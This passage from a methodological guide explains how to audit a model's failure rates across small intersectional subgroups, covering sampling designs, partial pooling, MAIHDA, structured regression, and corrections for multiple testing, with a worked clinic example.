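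Ferrara and colleagues chose a threshold of 30 because it is a common rule of thumb, and they tried other thresholds on the census data. Across all subgroups and 20 random splits of the data, the test flagged 1,159 violations with a threshold of 1 and 1,098 with a threshold of 10. Raising the threshold further, even to 1,000, made almost no difference.

They also showed how extreme a small subgroup's results must be before the test flags it. If 30% of decisions overall are unfavorable, a subgroup of ten needs at least six unfavorable decisions. If the overall share is 50%, the same subgroup needs at least nine. If the share is 90%, a subgroup of fewer than 35 cannot show a significant disadvantage even if every decision is unfavorable. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the smallest disparity that a test can detect at a given subgroup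 size the "resolution limit".

The same limit matters in the clinic when the evaluator wants to show that the model serves a group unusually well. If the overall failure rate is about 2.5%, a group with no failures needs nearly 150 messages before its failure rate is significantly lower than the overall rate.

The test can also flag groups too readily when failures are rare. The flat prior gives a failure rate of 50% as much initial weight as one of 2%. In the clinic, one failure in five messages would therefore be enough to flag a group, even though a group with the same failure rate as everyone else would have at least one failure in five messages about 12% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues let users replace the flat prior with one based on earlier data, and evaluators should do this when a model rarely fails.

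### Three ways to get the data

The simplest source is a natural sample, the cases that the model receives in ordinary use. It shows how often the model fails for each subgroup and how many people are affected, but it contains few cases from rare combinations. To detect the clinic's 3-point interaction in a natural sample, the evaluator would need about 87,000 urgent messages, of which only 870 would come from older non-native writers. If one message in ten is urgent, doctors would have to read 870,000 messages to find the 87,000 urgent ones.

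Oversampling the rarer groups reduces the number of messages doctors have to read. If the clinic's records show each patient's age and first language, the evaluator can draw an equal number of messages from each group. Doctors would then read about 68,000 messages to find the 6,800 urgent ones. The failure rate within each group remains accurate if the evaluator draws its messages at random, but an overall rate has to weight each group by its share of the clinic's messages. The simple average of the clinic's four rates is 5.25%, while the rate among its actual messages is 2.53%. Oversampling is also limited by how many messages the clinic has received. If older non-native writers send 1% of all messages, the clinic would need to have received 1.7 million messages to find 1,700 urgent ones from that group.

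Rahul and colleagues point out that traits tend to occur together in both kinds of sample. If older non-native writers send longer messages, and the model handles long messages badly, length alone could produce what looks like an interaction between age and language. The evaluator can adjust for length, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

A factorial test set avoids this problem because the evaluator assigns the traits independently. For example, the evaluator could write each urgent message in four versions, one for every combination of age and first language. The medical content is then the same in all four cells, so a difference in failure rates must come from how the versions present the traits.

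Using the same messages in every cell can also reduce the noise. If failures in the four versions were unrelated, detecting the clinic's interaction would still take about 1,700 messages, each in four versions. But a hard message often fails in several versions, and those failures partly cancel in the interaction calculation. In the best case, the interaction would come entirely from the 3% of messages that fail only in the older non-native version, and about 250 messages would be enough.

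Rahul and colleagues gave invented people mostly independent traits and tested only pairs of traits shared by at least 50 people. For rarer combinations, they used matched versions of the same person. The main sample was too small to detect an interaction between caste and class, but the matched versions revealed one in 12 of 13 models.

A factorial result depends on how the test conveys each trait. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three language models for medical, salary and legal advice while signalling the user's race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. They measured how each signal changed the answers. The average correlation between these changes was 0.98 for Black and white users with the same kind of signal, but 0.66 for different signals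 of the same race. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals made the model look more favorable to Black users and others less favorable.

The clinic's evaluator could indicate a non-native writer by adding a line to the patient's record or by rewriting the message with typical mistakes. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals and checking what else each one changes.

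| Data | What the evaluator can conclude | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sample | How often each subgroup experiences failures, and how many failures there are | Few cases from rare combinations |
| Oversampling | How often each subgroup experiences failures, including rare ones | Other traits may explain the differences |
| Factorial test set | Whether the traits, as the test conveys them, cause failures | Doesn't show how common the failures are in use |

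An evaluator who can collect two samples could use a factorial test set to look for interactions and a natural sample to estimate how many patients they affect.

### Why untested doesn't mean safe

Whatever the design, some subgroups will have too few cases to test. If the report lists them under "no problem found", readers will assume that they were tested with enough data to detect a problem, and small subgroups will be the most likely to appear safe.

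A nonsignificant result can be weak evidence that a small subgroup has no disparity. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated subgroups of different sizes, each with the same 15-point disparity. Its test detected the disparity in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 cases and about 95% when it had 120.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* treats this as a question about the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes a model meets a standard until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" presumes it doesn't until the data show it does. Suppose the clinic accepts failure rates of up to 8%, and the evaluator finds 3 failures in 50 messages from one group. The observed rate is 6%, but the upper end of its confidence interval is about 11.5%, so the model passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's. With 60 failures in 1,000 messages, the upper end would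 be 7.2% and the model would pass both. The pessimist's test suits deciding whether to release a model that could cause serious harm, because the developer has to collect enough data to show that the model is safe.

An evaluator can report that a subgroup has no important problem only if the confidence interval for the gap excludes every value large enough to matter. The following table assumes that the comparison group's failure rate is known to be 2% and that the clinic would act on a gap of 5 percentage points, a subgroup failure rate of 7%.

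| Failures in the subgroup | 95% interval for its failure rate | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 5% to 18% | Higher failure rate than the comparison group |
| 20 of 1,000 | 1.2% to 3.1% | No gap of 5 points or more |
| 1 of 30 | 0.1% to 17% | Unresolved |
| Too few cases to test | None | Not tested |

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also recommends the label "unresolved" and suggests collecting more data, pooling groups, or adopting safeguards that don't depend on a significant result. If a subgroup is too small for any of its failure rates to be informative, the evaluator can still look for other evidence of harm, such as how the system makes decisions, which features it uses, and records of past cases.

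## Estimating failure rates in small subgroups

Readers of an audit tend to look first at the subgroup with the highest failure rate. When subgroups are small, that rate probably overstates the true one. Suppose an evaluator divides the clinic's urgent messages into 20 subgroups of 50, and the model's true failure rate is 10% in every subgroup. On average, the highest observed rate would be about 18.5% and the lowest about 3%, a gap of more than 15 points due to chance alone. With 500 messages in each subgroup, the average gap would still be about 5 points.

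### Correcting exaggerated gaps

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that six common summaries of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance, are too high on average. In one simulation they divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. An evaluator who compares raw gaps could therefore conclude that a model treats 40 language groups less equally than 15 age groups even when the true rates vary by the same amount.

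The variance is the easiest of these summaries to correct. On average, the variance between observed rates equals the variance between true rates plus the average sampling variance, so the evaluator can subtract the average sampling variance. In the example of 20 subgroups, each rate has a sampling variance of 0.10 × 0.90 / 50 = 0.0018. The observed rates will also have a variance of about 0.0018, so subtracting leaves roughly the true variance of zero. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero.

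The correction is too small for tiny subgroups because the evaluator must estimate each sampling variance from the observed rate. A subgroup with a single message always has an observed rate of 0% or 100%, so the formula gives a sampling variance of zero.

Evaluators often calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the existing data and recalculates the result for each one. This adds sampling noise a second time, so in the same example the average gap in the new samples would be about 22 points. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the sampling variance when they use the bootstrap. They tested this correction on 100 simulated groups averaging 50 people each by counting how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

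| | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true rates | 0% | 0% | 99% or more |
| True rates from 10% to 90% | 10% to 15% | 60% to 68% | 93% to 95% |

They also tried it on a model that uses US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's success at identifying high earners varied by race and by age. With the double correction, the intervals included zero, so the apparent variation could have been noise. The oldest of the eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test data.

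A corrected variance measures how much failure rates differ across subgroups, but it doesn't identify which subgroups the model serves badly. To find them, the evaluator needs better estimates of each subgroup's failure rate.

### Partial pooling in one cell

Suppose the evaluator has only 12 urgent messages from older non-native writers, and the model misses 3 of them. The raw failure rate is 25%, although the true rate is 10%. The other three groups, if their effects add, predict 7%. Partial pooling combines the raw rate with the prediction by treating the prediction as extra data. If the evaluator gives it the weight of 40 messages, it contributes 40 × 0.07 = 2.8 failures:

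(3 + 2.8) / (12 + 40) ≈ 0.11

The pooled estimate is about 11%. With 300 failures in 1,200 messages, the raw rate would also be 25%, but the pooled estimate would be 24.4%, because the prediction would have little weight with that much data.

The weight depends on how far the evaluator expects true rates to be from the predicted rates. A weight of 40 corresponds to a typical distance of about 4 percentage points. If the evaluator expected a distance of 2 points, the weight would be about 160 and the estimate about 8%. With an expected distance of 8 points, the weight would be about 9 and the estimate about 17%.

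An evaluator with many subgroups can estimate this distance from the data by measuring how much the raw rates vary around the predicted rates and subtracting the variation due to sampling noise. Four cells are too few, because an additive prediction leaves only one interaction to measure.

Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average but biases them towards the prediction. If the true rate for older non-native writers is 10%, a raw rate based on 12 messages has a typical error of 8.7 points. Pooling with a weight of 40 reduces the typical error to 3.1 points, but over many samples the pooled estimates would average 7.7%, which is 2.3 points too low.

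### MAIHDA

Social epidemiologists use a form of partial pooling called intersectional MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). Clare Evans proposed it in 2015 and published it with colleagues in 2018. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on simulated blood-sugar readings from 33,000 people. Sex, race, education, income and age define 384 subgroups, 37 of which have fewer than ten people.

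The researcher starts with a model that has no terms for the individual traits. Each person's reading is the sum of the overall average, a random term shared by everyone in the same subgroup, and an individual remainder. The researcher assumes that the subgroup terms follow a bell curve and estimates their variance. Dividing this by the total variance gives the share of variation that lies between subgroups.

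Next, the researcher adds the main effects of all five traits but no products between them. Each subgroup's random term now represents what the main effects leave unexplained, which is how MAIHDA measures interaction. The model needs only 13 coefficients and a variance for the random terms, while an ordinary regression with every interaction would need 384 coefficients. The model also pools automatically, moving the estimates for small subgroups furthest towards the additive prediction.

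Finally, the researcher compares the variance between subgroups in the two models. If it falls from 10 to 1, the main effects account for 90% of the differences between subgroups and interaction for the remaining 10%.

Both percentages can look reassuring even when a model fails one subgroup badly. At the clinic, older non-native writers have five times the failure rate of younger native writers. If the four groups were equally large, differences between them would make up less than 2% of the total variance in failures, because most messages in every group succeed, and main effects would account for about 94% of that between-group variance.

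The share of variance between subgroups at least avoids the inflation that affects raw gaps. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, combined traits in increasingly complex ways in a gender-based violence survey of over 42,000 people and found no significant relationship between the number of subgroups and this share.

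### What MAIHDA's random term measures

For yes-or-no outcomes such as failures, researchers usually fit MAIHDA as a logistic regression. The random term then measures how far each subgroup's odds of failure differ from those predicted by multiplying the traits' separate odds ratios, so in the clinic it would show almost no interaction.

Converting the random term into percentage points doesn't give the additive interaction. In the clinic, the predicted rates with and without the term would differ by about 0.3 points, while the additive interaction is 3 points. As with any logistic regression, the evaluator has to apply the additive formula to the estimated rates or fit a linear model instead.

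Researchers also disagree about how to interpret MAIHDA's results. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that Lizotte and colleagues disputed what the method reveals about intersectional advantage and disadvantage, and that Evans and colleagues replied that these concerns were unfounded.

Even in a linear model, the random term can differ greatly from an interaction calculated against a reference group. If the clinic's four groups are the same size and there is no sampling noise, the best additive fit is as follows.

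| | Actual rate | Additive fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger native | 2% | 1.25% | +0.75 points |
| Younger non-native | 4% | 4.75% | −0.75 points |
| Older native | 5% | 5.75% | −0.75 points |
| Older non-native | 10% | 9.25% | +0.75 points |

The main effects absorb part of the interaction, and the fit spreads the rest evenly over the four groups. Someone who looked only at the last row would take the interaction to be 0.75 points. Applying the additive formula to all four differences recovers the full 3 points (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75).

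### How well MAIHDA works in simulations

*Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* (Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer, 2022) compared MAIHDA with raw rates, several regressions and four kinds of decision tree. It used simulated data for 192 subgroups with known rates, in which some traits truly interacted. The samples ranged from 2,000 to 200,000 people, and the outcomes affected about 3% or 15% of them.

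In the two smaller samples, which averaged 10 and 26 people per subgroup, MAIHDA was the most accurate of the realistic methods that allow for interaction, but no more accurate than a regression with main effects alone, which assumes no interactions. With so little data, MAIHDA shrinks the random terms so much that the two methods give nearly the same estimates. In samples of 50,000 or more, MAIHDA and most of the other methods that allow for interaction did better than the main-effects regression.

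In the simulation, pooling reduced sampling error but made the estimates for some subgroups more biased. With 5,000 people and an outcome that affected about 15% of them, the typical sampling error was about 7.7 points for raw rates and 1.5 for MAIHDA. The largest bias in any subgroup was 2 points for raw rates and 11.7 for MAIHDA.

The two methods can give quite different results on real data with larger subgroups. Mahendran and colleagues estimated how common high blood pressure was in 60 subgroups of a US health survey with 9,576 participants. For Black men aged 60 or over with incomes above the poverty line, the estimate was 76.5% with main effects alone and 65.3% with MAIHDA. For Hispanic women of the same age with incomes below the poverty line, it was 50.5% with main effects alone and 60.3% with MAIHDA.

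Evans and colleagues cite simulations with an average of 10.4 people per subgroup as evidence that MAIHDA can give accurate estimates, but they note that researchers haven't thoroughly studied how far this finding generalizes. In subgroups this small, average accuracy is poor evidence that the method can find an interaction.

### Structured regression for model evaluation

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) presents a pooling method developed specifically for audits. The method fits a linear regression to the subgroups' raw results, giving more weight to larger subgroups. The regression has a term for each value of each trait and a term for each full combination. It can also include other features that might explain poor performance, such as the length of a recording.

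The fitting procedure, called the lasso, penalizes large coefficients. With no penalty, the terms for full combinations make the estimates match the raw results exactly, while a very large penalty gives every subgroup the same estimate. The evaluator chooses a penalty in between by repeatedly fitting the regression to nine-tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

Herlihy and colleagues tested this on hospital records of diabetes patients. They trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and used 73,988 other admissions to calculate its true performance in 32 subgroups of race, age and gender. They then drew samples of 5,000 and tried to estimate that performance from each one. Nearly half the subgroups in a sample had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

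The study compared structured regression with raw results, two standard methods that pull each result towards the overall average (James–Stein and empirical Bayes), and a Bayesian method that models the classifier's scores. Across six performance measures, structured regression and the two standard methods had similar errors, well below those of the raw results and the Bayesian method. The improvement was greatest in subgroups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The Bayesian method's intervals were even narrower but missed the true value too often.

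*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related method that separately estimates how much rates vary with each trait and with each combination. The method was more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes records and on income predictions made by the language model Llama 3 70B. On speech recognition, it was about as accurate as the James–Stein method.

SureMap can also use results from other organizations that have tested the same model. In an evaluation of an income classifier on 50 US states and territories, using these results typically halved the estimation error compared with raw rates, though it made the estimates worse in two of them. The clinic could do something similar if other clinics used the same model and shared their counts.

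Most of SureMap's improvement came from the overall rate and main effects. When Khodak and colleagues analyzed each state separately, adding terms for pairs of traits made the estimates slightly worse. This suggests an additive prediction is a good starting point for most subgroups. However, an average over subgroups can hide large errors in the few with strong interactions.

### Testing which interaction terms are needed

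Herlihy and colleagues also use regression to test whether performance depends on interactions. They fit one model with only main effects and another that adds interaction terms, then check whether the added terms improve the fit more than chance would explain. They omit the lasso penalty, and they also omit the terms for full combinations because those would make the fit perfect. Because the regression is linear, this tests for interaction on the additive scale.

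To check the test, they created four versions of the diabetes data in which they knew what determined the outcome.

| What the outcome depended on | p-value for an age–race interaction |
|---|---|
| Age only | 0.576 |
| Age and race, with effects that add | 0.089 |
| A combination of age and race | 0.002 |
| Number of diagnoses only | Below 0.001 |

The test gave the right answer in the first three versions. In the fourth, it found a strong interaction between age and race, even after adjusting for the number of diagnoses, although the outcome depended on neither age nor race. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to use new data to confirm any interaction found this way.

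Treating related cases as independent can produce an apparent interaction. Herlihy and colleagues analyzed errors by five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white speakers. They found an interaction between race and gender, with p-values below 0.001, when they treated every recording as independent. After averaging errors across each speaker's recordings, they found evidence only for separate effects of race and gender. They conclude that the data support an additive pattern but don't rule out an interaction.

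### Bayesian estimates of fairness scores

Bayesian methods can also give a range of plausible values for a single fairness score. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, do this for differential fairness, which is based on the largest ratio between subgroups' rates. With raw rates, one subgroup with no failures makes this ratio infinite. One of their models pulls each subgroup's rate towards a prediction from a logistic regression with main effects, much as MAIHDA does.

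*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler approach that estimates each subgroup's rate separately, starting from the same prior. On synthetic data with six subgroups, one of them making up 5% of the cases, its error was lower than that of the bootstrap or smoothed raw rates at every sample size tested.

This approach doesn't borrow information from related subgroups, so it can still exaggerate the largest gap. To calculate the score, the evaluator repeatedly draws plausible rates around each observed rate and takes the largest ratio in each set of draws. If the prior is weak, the draws add noise to rates that already contain sampling noise, as the bootstrap does. With the earlier 20 subgroups and a flat prior, the average gap between the highest and lowest draws would again be about 22 points, even though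 the true gap is zero.

### Does pooling replace corrections for multiple tests?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) argued that researchers who use partial pooling usually don't need to correct for multiple comparisons. Pooling moves the estimates closer together, so fewer look remarkable, whereas a conventional correction leaves the estimates unchanged and requires stronger evidence. Some users of MAIHDA rely on this argument. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, a 2024 study, states that shrinkage reduces the risk of false positives and ensures reliable findings. Evans and colleagues more cautiously write that shrinkage "partially" overcomes the problem.

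The protection pooling gives depends on how much the true interactions vary. Suppose an evaluator estimates interactions in 100 subgroups, each with a standard error of 2 points, and flags a subgroup if its 95% interval after pooling excludes zero. If the true interactions follow a bell curve around zero, a subgroup is flagged only when its raw interaction reaches the following size.

| Typical size of true interactions (standard deviation) | Raw interaction needed for a flag |
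|---|---|
| 1 point | 8.8 points |
| 2 points | 5.5 points |
| 4 points | 4.4 points |

The threshold would be 3.9 points without pooling and 7 points with a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests. Pooling is therefore stricter than Bonferroni when true interactions are small, but has little effect when they are large.

This becomes a problem if a few subgroups have large interactions and the rest have none. Suppose five of the 100 subgroups have interactions of 20 points, some positive and some negative, and the other 95 have none. Those five raise the estimated typical interaction to about 4.5 points, so the threshold after pooling is only 4.3 points. The evaluator would flag all five real interactions and, on average, three false ones. Without pooling, the evaluator would average nearly five false flags, and with Bonferroni, rarely any.

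So pooling reduces false flags but doesn't guarantee a limit on them. MAIHDA produced some on data about invented people, as a later section describes. An evaluator who needs a guaranteed limit still needs a correction designed to provide one. Pooling remains useful for estimating the size of a flagged disparity, because conventional corrections don't reduce exaggerated estimates.

### When pooling hides the interaction

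Pooling towards an additive prediction assumes that interactions are small. If a subgroup has little data, this assumption largely determines the result. With 12 messages and a weight of 40, the evaluator's own data count for 12/52, or 23%, of the estimate. On average, the clinic's 3-point interaction would therefore appear as 0.7 points, rising to 2.1 with 100 messages and 2.9 with 1,000. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinking estimates towards a common value can make a model look fairer than it is, and advise evaluators to examine confidence intervals as well.

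The problem is worse when an evaluator splits one subgroup into many small cells. Suppose ten clinics use the same model, and each has 3 failures in 12 urgent messages from older non-native writers. Pooling each clinic's result separately with a weight of 40 gives an estimate of about 11% for each. But together the clinics have 30 failures in 120 messages, which is strong evidence that the true rate is well above 7%. The evaluator can detect this pattern by adding up the cells that share a pair of traits before pooling. If their combined rate is far from the prediction, the prediction should include an interaction between those two traits.

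The evaluator can also test the assumptions by repeating the analysis with a smaller weight, or by pooling towards a prediction that includes the interaction. If the estimate hardly changes, the subgroup's own data are probably sufficient. In the single clinic with 12 messages, the estimate ranged from 8% to 17% depending on the weight, so those messages can't establish whether the rate is close to 7%.

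The evaluator can also test the method on simulated data with the same subgroup sizes and a known interaction. If the method usually estimates a 3-point interaction as less than 1 point, a small pooled estimate from the real data is not evidence that the interaction is small.

Tests for interaction should use the original counts, because pooling moves the estimates towards the null hypothesis. If the true rate were 7%, the chance of 3 or more failures in 12 messages would be about 5%. That is weak evidence of an interaction, especially if this is one of many subgroups, but a reader who saw only the pooled estimate of 11% couldn't calculate this. An audit should publish the counts, the raw rate, the prediction and its weight beside every pooled estimate.

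## Testing a fixed list of subgroups

Once the evaluation plan lists the subgroups, the evaluator can test whether each one has a higher failure rate than the comparison group. Suppose the list has 100 subgroups and the model works equally well for all of them. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

Bender and Lange (2001) caution in *Adjusting for multiple testing* that this formula holds only for independent tests. Subgroups in an audit often share cases, as "older writers" and "older non-native writers" do, so their tests are not independent. The average number of false flags is still five, but they tend to occur together, so some audits have none and others have many.

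### Two ways to limit false flags

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag anywhere on the list. If an evaluator keeps it at 5%, at most one audit in twenty will contain a false flag. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, with the share counted as zero when an audit flags nothing. At a rate of 5%, an evaluator who flags 40 subgroups can expect about two of the flags to be false. This is an average over many audits, so a particular list may contain more.

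Family-wise control suits a public accusation, such as a report naming the groups a vendor's model serves badly, because one false accusation could harm the vendor and discredit the rest of the report. False-discovery control suits a list for follow-up, because engineers who plan to check 40 subgroups on new data lose little if two of them turn out to be fine.

### Correcting ten p-values

Suppose an audit of ten subgroups produces the p-values below. Without correction, the evaluator would flag the six subgroups with p-values under 0.05. The other columns show each procedure's threshold for each p-value.

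| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
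| 8 | 0.31 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Flags | 6 (uncorrected) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, each has at most a 0.5% chance of a false flag, so the chance of at least one false flag can't exceed the sum of those chances, 5%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* suggests this correction for groups with independent membership, but it also works for overlapping groups, although the overlap makes it stricter than necessary.

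Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 10, the next with 5% divided by 9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at the fourth. The chance of falsely flagging any subgroup is at most 5%. Suppose that six of the ten null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of those six, at least six tests remain, so the threshold is at most 5% divided by 6. The chance that any of the six p-values is that small is at most 5%. Holm's procedure needs no more assumptions than Bonferroni's and never flags fewer subgroups.

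The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and flags that subgroup and every one ranked before it. The reasoning is that ten tests with a cut-off of 0.019 produce at most 0.19 false flags on average, which is 3.8% of the five subgroups flagged. With a cut-off of 0.041, the figure would be 0.41 out of six, or 6.8%, which is above 5%.

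Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of flagged subgroups that are false discoveries, so adding obvious findings can lead it to flag doubtful ones too. If the evaluator added 20 subgroups with p-values near zero, it would also flag the subgroup with a p-value of 0.041, although the evidence about that subgroup hadn't changed. Bonferroni would flag only one of the original ten. *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) argues that false-discovery control can't generally replace family-wise control, and this effect of adding subgroups is one reason to agree.

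### Subgroups that overlap

In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. Later work extended it to some forms of positive correlation, in which a chance excess in one subgroup makes an excess in another more likely. Subgroups that share messages often have this kind of correlation. So do separate subgroups compared with the same reference group, because a failure rate that is low by chance in the reference group makes all of them look worse. But if the evaluator compares each subgroup with the overall rate, some correlations are negative, because older writers can only have a higher failure rate than average if younger writers have a lower one.

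The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any correlation between the tests. It divides the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is 2.9 for ten tests and 5.2 for 100. In the example, the procedure flags fewer subgroups than Holm, even though Holm limits a stricter error rate. An evaluator with a short list and complicated overlaps can therefore use Holm, since keeping the chance of any false flag below 5% also keeps the expected share of flags that are false below 5%. Benjamini–Yekutieli can flag more subgroups than Holm when a long list contains many real disparities.

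Resampling accounts for the actual overlap between subgroups. The evaluator divides each subgroup's gap by its standard error, then randomly shuffles the failures and successes among the messages while keeping each message's traits fixed. After each shuffle, the evaluator recalculates every standardized gap and records the largest. After several thousand shuffles, the evaluator flags each subgroup whose real standardized gap is larger than 95% of the recorded maximums. If 100 test statistics all had pairwise correlations of 0.9, the threshold for a one-sided test would be about 2.4 standard errors, compared with 3.3 for Bonferroni.

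Shuffling simulates a model whose failures are unrelated to any trait. If some subgroups have real disparities, shuffling can misestimate the noise in the others. A bootstrap, which resamples messages together with their outcomes, avoids this but requires reasonably large subgroups. Both methods must keep each patient's messages together, and a test for interaction requires a different simulation that preserves the main effects.

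| Procedure | Error rate it limits | What it assumes about overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise | Nothing |
| Holm | Family-wise | Nothing |
| Largest gap after resampling | Family-wise | Resampling reproduces the overlap and noise |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery | Independent tests or suitable positive correlation |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | False discovery | Nothing |

### Which tests to correct together

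The results of all these procedures depend on the length of the list. If the evaluator dropped the four subgroups with the highest p-values after seeing the results, both Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg would flag all six remaining subgroups. If the evaluator instead added 90 subgroups with p-values above 0.05, neither procedure would flag any.

Researchers can choose which tests to correct together, and *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) observes that they often follow custom rather than principle. An audit plan should therefore fix the list in advance. Roy and colleagues, for example, applied Benjamini–Hochberg across the combinations of disease and trait they had specified beforehand.

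The list shouldn't automatically include every test in the audit. If the clinic's main question is whether the model serves older non-native writers worse than younger native writers, the evaluator can test that first at the full 5% level and treat the other subgroups as a separate list. Frane likewise doubts that any competent statistician would adjust a study's main test to account for a set of descriptive follow-up tests.

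### Rothman's case against correction

Kenneth Rothman, who proposed the pie model of causation, rejected all such corrections in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls his objection the clearest one, and researchers still cite Rothman's paper to defend uncorrected tests.

His practical argument is that corrections prevent false findings only by missing more real ones. In the list of ten, Bonferroni leaves out four of the six subgroups with p-values below 0.05, and the model may perform poorly on some of those four. Rothman also objected to the "universal null hypothesis", his name for the assumption behind routine correction that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He argued that science assumes nature follows regular laws, so researchers who study nature instead of random numbers will make fewer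 errors if they don't correct. He thought they should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

Frane replies that false flags accumulate even if most of the null hypotheses are false. With only two true null hypotheses, the chance of a false flag is nearly 10%. Holm and Bonferroni also test each subgroup separately, so using them doesn't imply that chance explains every result. To reduce missed findings, Frane recommends larger samples, or waiting for a larger study before claiming anything. This is harder in an audit, where many more cases of a rare combination of traits may never become available.

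Rothman later wrote that corrections are easier to defend in studies of psychic phenomena than in studies of drugs, where real effects are expected. Frane answers that a correction depends on the number of tests, not on how plausible the effects are. But plausibility affects the share of flags that are false. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level without correction and has an 80% chance of detecting each real disparity. If 50 subgroups have a real disparity, the evaluator will flag about 40 of them and 2.5 subgroups without one, so 6% of the flags will be false. If only five have one, the evaluator will flag about four of them and nearly five subgroups without one, so more than half of the flags will be false.

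Rothman's advice would do little harm in the first audit and a lot in the second, and the evaluator doesn't know beforehand which kind of audit it will be. Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable compromise because its cut-off becomes more lenient when many p-values are small.

### Weighing the cost of each error

Sander Greenland, another epidemiologist, agrees with neither side. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that the right correction depends on how much harm each kind of error does. They consider Bonferroni justified only if real effects are very unlikely and false positives do far more harm than missed findings for everyone with a stake in the result. They also reject Rothman's advice for large exploratory searches, where people can't judge by intuition how many findings are due to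 chance. They think a study can defensibly omit a formal correction when it asks one focused question with a few related tests and reports them all equally. For most other cases they prefer multilevel models, a form of partial pooling.

Suppose it costs the clinic $1,000 to investigate a false flag and $20,000 to miss a real disparity. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the disparity is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If the clinic would instead respond to a flag by switching the model off, a false flag might cost $20,000 and a missed disparity $1,000, so the chance would have to exceed about 95%. The same p-value could therefore justify investigating but not switching the model off.

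Choosing a correction is difficult because a false flag harms the vendor, while a missed disparity harms patients. *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021) concludes that vehement disagreement is inevitable, because the appropriate correction depends heavily on how serious people consider each error, which they rarely state. It recommends that researchers publish their goals and analysis plans in advance.

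If the parties can't agree on how serious each kind of error is, the evaluator can report results at several levels of strictness. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (Aisbett, 2024) proposes this for single hypotheses instead of searching for one ideal significance level. In the list of ten subgroups, Benjamini–Hochberg flags one at a false discovery rate of 1%, five at 5% and six at 10%.

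Economists have proposed correcting for a different reason, to discourage people from running many tests in the hope of a lucky result. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026), a regulator sets the significance level, and a company then decides whether a study is worth its cost. The best level for each test is the cost of the study divided by the product of the number of tests and the company's gain from each positive result. If a study with a single test costs $1 million and an approval is worth $20 million, the level is 5%. Adding a second test at no extra cost halves the level to 2.5%, as Bonferroni does. If the second test doubles the cost of the study, the level stays at 5%.

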